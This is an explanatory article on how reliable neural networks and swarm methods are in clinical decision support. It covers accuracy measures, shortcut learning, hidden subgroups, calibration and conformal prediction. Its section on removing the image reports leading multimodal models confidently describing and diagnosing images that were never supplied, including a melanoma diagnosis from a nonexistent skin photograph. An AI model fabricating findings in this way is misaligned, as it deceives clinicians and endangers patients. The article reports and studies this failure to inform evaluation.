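# How reliable are neural networks and swarm methods in medical decision support?

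## What do neural networks and swarm methods contribute to a clinical decision?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient information or a recommendation about a particular case. The oldest kind follows rules written by people, such as an alert when a new prescription conflicts with a recorded allergy. Much of the newer kind uses neural networks, which are models with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that developers set by training the model on examples. A trained network turns an input, such as a scan, into an output, such as a probability. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, take in text and respond with text, and clinicians now ask them medical questions.

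Swarm methods are named after flocks of birds and colonies of insects, which coordinate their movement without a leader. In medicine, the term covers methods for tuning a model, pooling the judgement of several doctors, and training one model across several hospitals. A neural network can produce a finding about a patient by itself, while swarm methods mostly change how the network is developed or how doctors reach a shared answer.

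In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) estimated that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the US had predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Their definition includes older statistical models as well as machine learning, so this is not the share of hospitals using neural networks. Only about half of the hospitals answered the survey. About nine in ten of the hospitals with predictive AI used it to forecast how inpatients would fare, while fewer than half used it to recommend treatments.

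Individual clinicians have adopted AI faster. Monthly users of OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment and management; 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, said that information on how this use affects patients is still limited.

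### One X-ray, from image to decision

A 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a fever and a cough. The doctor suspects pneumonia, an infection in which the air sacs of the lung fill with fluid, and orders a chest X-ray. The hospital uses a neural network to score such images. The patient and his numbers are invented, but the steps are typical.

The detector records how much radiation gets through the chest at each point, and the computer stores the result as a grid of brightness values. Fluid stops more of the rays than air does, so it looks paler. Healthy lung can also look dense if the patient cannot take a full breath or lies twisted on the table. Early in the illness, the image may contain no sign of it, in which case no software can detect it from the image.

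The grid then goes through the network layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its parameters, adds up the results, and passes the sums on after a simple adjustment, such as setting negative values to zero. In image networks, the early layers usually respond to edges and fine texture, and the later ones to larger shapes. The last layer produces a single number between 0 and 1, which is 0.62 for this patient. The arithmetic is reliable, but the parameters reflect whatever went together with pneumonia in the training images, which may have been something other than the disease. The man may also be unlike anyone in those images. The doctor can read 0.62 as a 62% chance only if the network is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

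To turn a score into a finding, somebody, usually the manufacturer or the hospital, has to pick a threshold, such as 0.30, and the software flags every image that scores above it. A lower threshold would miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms, so the choice depends on how many needless courses of antibiotics are acceptable to avoid one missed pneumonia. Engineers cannot determine that from the data. A threshold that suits a crowded emergency department in January may also be a poor choice for a clinic where hardly anyone has pneumonia.

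Next the software turns the flag into words or an action. It may move the image to the top of the radiologist's queue, display "suggestive of pneumonia", or propose an antibiotic. Proposing an antibiotic often requires hand-written rules on top of the network. *Enhancing Medical Learning and Reasoning Systems* (Ng, 2024), a single-author preprint comparing system designs, describes one arrangement in which a learned model processes the raw data and a rule-based component then draws the conclusion. In such a system, the network can be right about the lung and the advice can still be wrong if a rule is out of date or the rule-based component has no record of the patient's penicillin allergy.

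Finally, the doctor weighs the recommendation against the examination, the blood tests and the history. Perhaps the man has heart failure, which also puts fluid in the lungs and can look much the same on a film. The doctor may accept a wrong flag or dismiss a right one. This is the last point at which a person can stop an earlier error, and doing so is hard because a flag from a crooked film looks the same as a flag from a good one. However, the doctor has information that the software lacked.

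### Training, held-out testing and the reference standard

To set the parameters, developers collect many X-rays and label each one "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The network scores an image, a formula measures the error between the score and the label, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection. One standard formula defines the error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If the patient does have pneumonia, an output of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1 and an output of 0.05 gives an error of about 3, so confident mistakes change the parameters most.

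A network with millions of parameters can fit its training images almost perfectly, partly by memorising them, so its score on those images is a poor measure of how well it will do on new patients. Developers therefore keep some patients out of training and test the network on them afterwards. All of a patient's images must stay in the same group, because a network trained on one X-ray of a man can do well on another by matching it to the first. Careful developers also use a separate group of patients to choose settings and thresholds, since repeated tuning against the test patients would gradually fit the network to them too.

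All of this depends on the labels, which come from a reference standard, the best available determination of what the patient had. No single test for pneumonia is conclusive in every case, so developers might use one radiologist's written report, the majority view of three radiologists, or a panel that also reviews CT scans, laboratory results and the later course of the illness. Written reports are cheap and exist in the hundreds of thousands, while a panel is more accurate but slow and expensive.

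If radiologists' reports supply the labels, the test measures agreement with radiologists. When the network flags a faint pneumonia that the radiologists overlooked, the correct finding counts as a false alarm. The network may also learn from their labels to miss a kind of pneumonia that they tend to overlook. Those misses then count as correct answers, and the test results don't reveal the error.

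### The basic measures of accuracy

Take 1,000 held-out patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia by the reference standard, and an invented network with its threshold at 0.30.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 680 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 680 of 800, or 85%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 180 of 300, or 60%. A doctor who sees a flag mostly wants to know the positive predictive value, but developers more often advertise sensitivity and specificity.

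Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the same network were used in a clinic where only 20 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag 18 of those 20 and 147 of the 980 healthy patients. Only 18 of the 165 flags, about 11%, would be correct.

Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, is misleading in that clinic because the network gets 85%, while a tool that never flagged anyone would get 98%.

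Each of these figures applies to one threshold, while the area under the curve (AUC) covers all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients flagged as the threshold moves from highest to lowest.

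The table gives only a range for the AUC. There are 200 × 800 = 160,000 ways to pair a diseased patient with a healthy one. In 180 × 680 = 122,400 of these pairs, the diseased patient is above the threshold and the healthy one below it, so the order is certainly right. In 20 × 120 = 2,400 pairs, it is certainly wrong. In the rest, both patients fall on the same side and the table does not record their scores, so their order is unknown. The AUC must therefore lie between 0.765 and 0.985. Conversely, a hospital cannot work out from an AUC alone how many pneumonias it would miss.

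### Three things with the name "swarm"

A swarm optimiser is a search algorithm. Training sets a network's parameters, but developers must choose other settings, such as the number of layers, the size of each nudge, or which measurements to feed in. Trying every combination would take far too long. In particle swarm optimisation, the best-known swarm method, each candidate combination is a point that moves through the space of possible choices. At every step, the program shifts each point partly along its previous path, partly towards the best spot it has reached so far, and partly towards the best spot any point has reached. The search ends with one set of choices, and in the case of the man with the cough, a developer's computer completed it long ago.

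A human swarm is a group of people who reach one answer together, in real time, through software that weighs their inputs. For example, several radiologists might look at a patient's X-ray at the same time, each pulling a shared marker on the screen towards or away from "pneumonia". They can all see the marker move and can change their minds as it does. This doesn't require a neural network. The group can replace a single reader or supply labels for the reference standard.

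In swarm learning, several hospitals train one model together by exchanging model parameters but not patient data, without a central server. *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications* (Tajabadi, Martin and Heider, 2024) compares it with the more common federated learning, in which a central server collects the hospitals' models, combines them and sends the result back. In swarm learning, every hospital connects directly to every other. This suits a small group of institutions that know one another, and it lets a model learn from patient records that privacy law would prevent the hospitals from sharing.

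These techniques have little in common besides the name. The members of the swarm are candidate settings in the optimiser, doctors in the human swarm, and hospitals in swarm learning. Evidence that one technique works is not evidence that another does, even if a paper or vendor credits the result to "swarm intelligence". Tajabadi and colleagues note that some authors have also used "swarm learning" to mean particle swarm optimisation. The term's present meaning dates from 2021, when Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues introduced it for collaborative training between peers. An article with "swarm learning" in its title may still be about either.

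### Informing, recommending and deciding

The same network can have different roles in the man's care. It informs the decision when it outlines a pale patch in the lower left lung and leaves the interpretation to the doctor. It recommends when it proposes treating him for pneumonia. It makes the decision when he is treated or sent home based on its output.

Regulators have a scheme that looks similar. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* grades risk from I to IV by how serious the patient's condition is and whether the output is used to inform clinical management, to drive it, or to treat or diagnose. For a serious condition, these three uses fall in categories I, II and III respectively; for a critical condition, they fall in II, III and IV. But a doctor may still approve every result from a tool that "diagnoses" in this sense, so the risk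 category does not show who makes the final decision.

Autonomy is the better measure of what a system contributes to a clinical decision. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (International Medical Device Regulators Forum, 2025) treats autonomy as a spectrum. At one end, a user considers the output while making their own decision. Further along, the output takes effect without approval, but a user supervises and can stop it. At the far end, the output affects care with no user intervention.

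The word "autonomous" alone doesn't show how much control a clinician keeps. The American Medical Association maintains the codes US doctors use to report their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, divides autonomous software into three levels. At Level I, a clinician must still accept or reject each recommendation. Level II software gives warning before it acts and allows a reasonable chance to cancel the action. Level III software starts the action itself and continues unless a clinician steps in, and doctors review its performance, typically over many interventions.

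Relying on a tool as the final word means that no one checks the individual case before the output takes effect. Level I doesn't meet this definition, whatever its label, but Level III does, because a review of last month's results comes too late to help today's patient. Level II depends on whether anyone reads the warning. Much ordinary practice also depends on what the doctor does, since one who clicks "accept" on every recommendation is relying on the tool as the final word, even if the software hasn't changed.

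A tool can also make the final decision for some patients but not others. IMDRF gives the example of software that filters out normal findings by itself and refers abnormal ones to a clinician. With the 1,000 patients in the table, the doctor would read only 300 X-rays and could catch the 120 false alarms. The 20 missed pneumonias would be among the 700 X-rays that nobody reads, an error rate of just under 3%. Whether a hospital can accept that depends largely on what happens to those 20 patients next, including whether anyone asks them to return if their fever persists.

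## Why can a network score well for the wrong reason?

Training reduces an error that depends only on the network's output and the label, not on how the network gets from the image to that output. If images from one scanner are labeled "pneumonia" more often than other images, a parameter that responds to that scanner's slight graininess reduces the error, and training strengthens it just as it would strengthen a parameter that responds to fluid in the lung. A pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease is called a shortcut.

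Shortcuts are often easier for a network to learn than the signs of disease. A metal letter in the corner of a film looks much the same every time, whereas pneumonia can be faint and varies in shape. Once the network has used the letter to remove most of its error, the little error left barely adjusts its parameters towards recognising pneumonia. Testing on held-out patients from the same hospitals doesn't expose the problem, because their films have the same letters in the same corners.

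### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues measured how much a network can gain this way in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays also counted any pneumonia that the radiologist's report mentioned as a possibility.

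The published counts show how much a model could reduce its training error by identifying only the hospital. Across the NIH and Mount Sinai films combined, a model that gave every film the overall pneumonia rate of about 10% would have an average error of 0.33, measured by the negative logarithm as before. A model that could identify only the hospital, and gave each film that hospital's rate, would have an average error of 0.22, a third lower, without using any information from the lungs.

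A network that recognized only the hospital would also get a high AUC. About 91% of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH, so if we pair each pneumonia film with each of the others, the hospital alone ranks the pneumonia film higher in 73% of pairs. In another 25%, both films come from the same hospital, so they tie, and a tie counts as half. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this on held-out films.

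Their actual network, trained on films from both hospitals, scored 0.931 on the two together but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, where recognising the hospital could not help. A second network, trained to identify where a film came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the films from these two hospitals. A third, trained to identify the department, correctly classified all 6,254 Mount Sinai test films as coming from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency films were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only on later inspection.

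This evidence doesn't prove that the pneumonia network relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, so Zech and colleagues tested it by changing only how common pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and NIH. With a rate of 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals together and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two together and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but the rise at the other two hospitals is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

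During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the collections could serve as a perfect shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Its positive X-rays came from a repository of 408 images gathered from journal figures and websites, and its negative X-rays came from NIH. The detector did well on held-out X-rays from these collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

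The researchers then edited films to test particular shortcuts. Radiographers put a marker on each film to distinguish left from right, and its style differed between the collections. In one pair of films, swapping the markers multiplied the network's estimate of the odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 by about a million. When the researchers swapped random patches of the same size instead, only about 4 in 1,000 swaps had a larger effect.

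Testing a network at another hospital may not reveal some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray, even at new hospitals. If men have the disease more often at both hospitals, a network can improve its accuracy at both by recognising men.

### Good averages that hide a failing subgroup

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH films. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, so the team sorted all the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was present. The network's AUC was 0.87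 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

Since 80% of the cases had drains, the overall figure mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. A detector is meant for the other 20%, whose condition can kill them.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for unlabelled subgroups within a category. A network can fail on one of these subgroups and still have a good average score. A shortcut is only one possible cause. Another of their networks found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, which were 6% of the total and, on these figures, about a third of the misses. The likely cause here is that the signs are faint and there were few examples.

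Such subgroups are hard to find. A radiologist can list and label subtypes in advance, but this misses any that aren't on the list. Reviewing the errors, as the team did with the drains, can miss a subtype too rare to produce many of them. A program can also group films by the numbers inside the network and compare error rates between groups. In the pneumothorax data, 84% of the low-error group had drains, compared with 17% of the high-error group, which would have been a strong hint. The same method found nothing useful on a set of bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests a reason. Training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so a difference in image quality that lowers accuracy may barely change those internal numbers.

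### Labels that record care, and inputs that leak the answer

A label can also measure something other than what the clinician wants to know. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One of the models produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

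The pattern was real. Doctors considered pneumonia so dangerous for asthmatic patients that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

Some invented figures show why this is dangerous. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia would die if doctors sent them home with antibiotics, and 5% die after intensive care. Nearly all of them get intensive care, so the records show a death rate of about 5%, compared with 11% for pneumonia patients in general. A model that predicts 5% matches the records, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs the 20% figure, which isn't in the data because doctors hardly ever sent such patients home. Testing the model on held-out patients can't reveal the mistake, because they received the same care.

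Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up the inputs with a fixed weight for each. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they could not find out what else the networks had learned. In logistic regression, they could change the weight for asthma directly.

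That caution looks justified. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a model that graphs the effect of each input, and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients. They suspected that the reason was again earlier and more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, the old network had probably learned such patterns too, but nobody knew at the time.

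Training a model on billing codes creates a similar problem, because staff enter the codes to claim payment. The model learns to predict which patients a hospital will bill for pneumonia, which depends on coding rules as well as on whether the patient has the disease.

Inputs can leak the answer if someone recorded them after suspecting the diagnosis. For the man with the cough, an antibiotic order in his record would predict pneumonia very well, but the doctor wants the model's advice before writing that order. The chest drain leaks the answer in the same way, through an image. To prevent such leaks, developers should give the model only what the record contained when the doctor would consult the model.

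Subtler leaks can remain even then. In the data that Caruana and colleagues used, a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function, usually meant that nobody had measured it. Their model predicted a lower risk for these patients, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. Its predictions thus partly reflected doctors' impressions, and they would go wrong in a hospital that tests everyone. Using the test patients to help choose inputs also leaks the answer, a particular danger with swarm optimisers.

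### Removing the image

Researchers can check a multimodal model, which takes both an image and a written question, by asking the question without the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which combine a short case description, an image and several possible answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 80.9% correctly with the image and 67.6% without it. On similar questions from *JAMA*, removing the image lowered its score by only 3.7 percentage points.

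These results alone don't prove a fault, since a case description can legitimately point to the diagnosis. The team therefore picked 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on them with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing would give 20%. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it mostly refused to answer, which is what a clinical tool should do.

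Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that four leading models of 2025 kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing and the prompt didn't mention it. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10%. Unlike the radiologists, the model had trained on over half a million questions from the same benchmark, so the result mainly shows how predictable the benchmark is.

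Answers are predictable partly because of how people write multiple-choice questions. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested openly available models on six medical image sets. Average accuracy was 62.6% with everything supplied, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. The correct option is often the longest and most specific. When the team edited 306 such questions to remove the difference in length, accuracy fell by 6.6 points.

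A model that scores well without the image can answer the questions without it, but may still use an image when there is one, as both Asadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Supplying the wrong image is a better test of whether the model uses it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports such a test on eight openly available systems with 2,548 yes-or-no questions. The researchers replaced each film with one from a patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. One system answered yes whatever the film. Four others used the film but still repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were wrong for the new film. Where the image was necessary, the best multimodal system beat a text-only medical model by 10.4% in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The film therefore contributes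 something, but less than the headline scores suggest.

A more immediate danger in the clinic is that a failed upload could produce a plausible diagnosis with no warning that the image was missing. When Asadi and colleagues asked leading models about images without attaching them, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. In one experiment, Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed melanoma from a skin photograph that didn't exist. Newer models may do better, although in this study the newest version sometimes did worse than its predecessor.

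### What heat maps and written explanations can reveal

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. One common method changes a reference image gradually into the patient's image and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. When DeGrave and colleagues applied it to their COVID-19 detectors, the maps often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the film, where radiologists don't look for the disease. Highlights outside the lungs are a good reason to suspect that a detector is relying on something other than signs of disease.

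A bright spot inside the lungs is much weaker evidence that the network has recognised disease. The heat map shows where the network found something useful but not what it was, and a scanner's contrast or sharpness affects the lungs along with the rest of the film. Zech and colleagues divided films into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux found bias from the dataset even though the heat maps agreed with the areas that radiologists considered important. Heat maps are most useful for suggesting an experiment, such as swapping the markers.

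Written explanations are even less trustworthy. The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained never received the films, but it wrote justifications about them that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. If software reports a pale patch in the lower left lung, the doctor has to look at the film to know whether the patch is there.

Caruana's graphs are a better kind of explanation because they are the model itself, and an expert can edit them. On the pneumonia data they were no less accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843). But they need named inputs, like age and asthma, and nobody could learn anything from a graph for every pixel of an X-ray. Even the asthma graph only showed that the predicted risk fell, and someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to work out why.

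### How far the remedies work

Better data collection has the most support. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative films in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. However, each network detects only the shortcut its developers had in mind. One of the three datasets came from BIMCV, a Spanish collection. DeGrave and colleagues had also combined positive films from BIMCV with negative films from the same region, and networks trained on them still performed poorly on films from elsewhere.

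*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that more data of the same kind does not necessarily solve the problem. A network trained on a million films with the same telltale marker learns to use the marker. In the experiment by Zech and colleagues, balancing the disease rate between hospitals closed the gap but gave a much lower score. Developers can also balance only the factors they know about. Cropping the image to the lungs removes markers and text but leaves contrast and sharpness unchanged.

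Some training methods give extra weight to the patients a model serves worst. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that these methods generally assume the relevant groups can be identified, but that the records needed to do so are often incomplete or missing. For example, nobody had recorded the chest drains until a radiologist labelled them.

For multimodal models, most of the effort has gone into repairing the tests. Asadi and colleagues remove every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. About a quarter of the questions remain, and on a microscopy benchmark GPT-5.1's accuracy falls from 61.5% to 15.4%. Those questions have up to five options, so 15.4% is worse than random guessing. The filter keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. This may favour questions with misleading text, so the filter itself probably causes part of the fall.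 The team therefore uses the cleaned scores to compare models, not to measure their ability. Wang and colleagues built a cleaned set of 1,000 questions on which text-only accuracy is 5.2%, also far below chance, so the same caution applies.

Cleaner tests do not change the models themselves. Asadi and colleagues also report a companion study of a heart-imaging system that compares its answers with those it would give if the question were altered or the image removed. The system completely stopped describing images it had not been given and kept its diagnostic accuracy, though this is a single system tested by its own developers. A hospital can get part of the benefit by having its software reject any request that arrives without an image. Neither check would catch a network that relies on a marker in the corner of the film, because removing the film also removes the marker.

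## Can a network tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A hospital could accept a network that is sometimes wrong if doctors reviewed the doubtful cases and the network was reliable on the rest. The simplest way to find the doubtful cases is to look at the network's output. An X-ray that scores 0.55 seems doubtful, while one that scores 0.98 or 0.03 seems clear. This works only if scores near 0 or 1 are rarely wrong.

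### Why 90% can mean 70%

The last layer of a network adds up its inputs to produce a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A fixed formula then converts the logit to a number between 0 and 1. The result looks like a probability, but the formula doesn't ensure that it matches how often patients have the disease.

In principle, training should make a network's outputs match the true probabilities, because with unlimited examples the logarithmic error is lowest on average when they do. But once a large network classifies almost all of its limited training images correctly, it can reduce the error further only by pushing its outputs closer to 0 and 1.

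Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the gap between networks' stated confidence and their accuracy on small everyday photographs in 100 categories. The average gap was 4.9 percentage points for an old five-layer network and 16.5 for a modern one with 110 layers. Late in the training of one large network, its error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. Developers who choose the most accurate network may therefore be choosing an overconfident one.

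Suppose a network gives each of 100 patients a 90% chance of pneumonia, but only 70 of them have it. A doctor relying on those probabilities would expect 10 false alarms and get 30. The Brier score measures such errors as the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0. The 70 patients with pneumonia contribute 0.01 each and the other 30 contribute 0.81 each, so the mean is 0.25. A tool that gave every patient a 50% chance would also score 0.25, regardless of how many had pneumonia. If the network had given each patient a 70% chance, it would have scored 0.21.

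A network can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities. If we add a second group of 100 patients, 10 of whom have pneumonia, and the network gives each of them a 40% risk, its AUC over all 200 patients is 0.81. A network that correctly gave the two groups 70% and 10% would have the same AUC, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Its Brier score would be better, at 0.15 instead of 0.215. The first network would lead a doctor who treats anyone with a risk above 30% to treat the whole second group.

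### Recalibration

Developers can often repair the probabilities without retraining the network. In temperature scaling, they divide every logit by one number, the temperature T, before the formula turns it into a probability. They choose the T that gives the lowest logarithmic error on held-out patients. If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 50%. For the first group above, an output of 90% corresponds to a logit of about 2.2; dividing by 2.6 gives 0.85, which corresponds to 70%. The AUC doesn't change because the patients stay in the same order.

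On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the average gap from 16.5 points to 1.3. It usually matched or outperformed more complicated methods in the tests by Guo and colleagues. However, a single temperature can't correct every kind of error. In the second group, the same temperature would change 40% to 46%, further from the true 10%. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds a constant to the logits and could correct both groups.

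Both methods assume that future patients resemble those used for the adjustment. A network calibrated where 20% of patients have pneumonia will overstate the risk in a clinic where 2% do, even if the disease looks the same on X-rays. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which dataset shift worsened both accuracy and calibration.

### Equal test scores, different networks

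Training starts from parameters that are at least partly random, and different starting values lead to different networks, which usually score about the same on held-out patients. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). These models may behave differently on patients unlike those in the test, and the training data do not determine which model the developers get.

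In one study, researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the eye. The networks differed only in the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test of 3,712 images, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

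No test on the familiar cameras could have shown the developers which of those two networks to prefer. A temperature chosen on those cameras would have been about the same for both networks, so it could not have corrected both on the fifth camera. The hospital markers were a different problem, because relying on them improved performance on the training data. Here, several solutions fit the training data equally well, and which one a network learns depends on chance.

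### Ensembles and unfamiliar images

Developers can let a model abstain by scoring its confidence in each prediction and referring the patient to a doctor when the score is below a threshold. The usual score is the network's highest output probability. A higher threshold sends more patients to doctors. Ideally, every correct prediction would score above every incorrect one, so raising the threshold would remove the errors first (*A Canary in the Neural Mine*, 2026).

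To make use of underspecification, developers train an ensemble of networks from different random starts, average their outputs, and treat disagreement as a warning. If five networks all give the man with the cough about 0.62, his film is probably ambiguous. If their outputs range from 0.10 to 0.95, the training data did not determine how to interpret a film like his.

But networks that learned from the same films can all be wrong at once. If a marker in the corner predicts the label, they will probably all use it. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* reports that three quite different designs failed on the same scans from outside their training data, where tumour size mattered more than design. Ensembles also take more computing power to run, and *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*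 (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports that recent comparisons found such methods do not consistently beat the confidence of a single network.

Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs. The output layer reduces hundreds or thousands of internal numbers to one per diagnosis, which can discard the evidence that an image is unusual. A detector can compare the internal numbers with those for the training images and reject any image whose numbers differ too much. This should stop a network trained on chest X-rays from scoring an X-ray of a knee.

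Checking whether an image is unfamiliar is less useful for subtler problems. A network may easily classify an unfamiliar image yet misclassify a familiar-looking one, such as a chest film that looks healthy because early pneumonia has left no sign on it. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) found that a skin-lesion system had limited ability to separate out images showing diagnoses it had not been built for.

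### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the target is 90%, and the hospital has 99 patients with known diagnoses who were not in the network's training data. For each, the software calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the true diagnosis, so a large score means a bad prediction. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.55. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.55 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.45. The man whose probability of pneumonia was 0.62 gets "pneumonia" alone, while a patient with a probability of 0.50 gets both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia".

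The guarantee depends on where the new patient's score ranks among 100 scores, his own and those of the 99 calibration patients. If he is the same sort of patient as the other 99, his score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains his true diagnosis. In general, with n calibration patients, the software takes the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) states that if the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, the set contains the true diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α.

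Patients are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so the new patient could equally have been any of the others. The network doesn't have to be good or calibrated, but a poor one produces larger sets, which are less useful.

The guarantee is an average over all patients, so a tool can meet it and still fail those who are ill. Coverage (the share of sets that contain the true answer) can be high even for a useless tool. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a tool that always answers "no pneumonia" would reach 90%. On a set of skin images, Mehrtens and colleagues found that coverage was above the promised level for ordinary moles and below it for melanomas. The imbalance can also go the other way. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, a language model predicted which intensive care patients would die. Overall coverage exceeded 90%, but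 coverage for survivors was below the promised level.

Mehrtens and colleagues warn against letting software act alone whenever the set contains one diagnosis, because the guarantee does not cover those patients separately. With two possible diagnoses, software could list both for 90% of patients, give a single wrong answer for the other 10%, and still meet a 90% target. Other methods do guarantee accuracy among the accepted cases, but they also need calibration data that resemble future patients, sometimes thousands of images.

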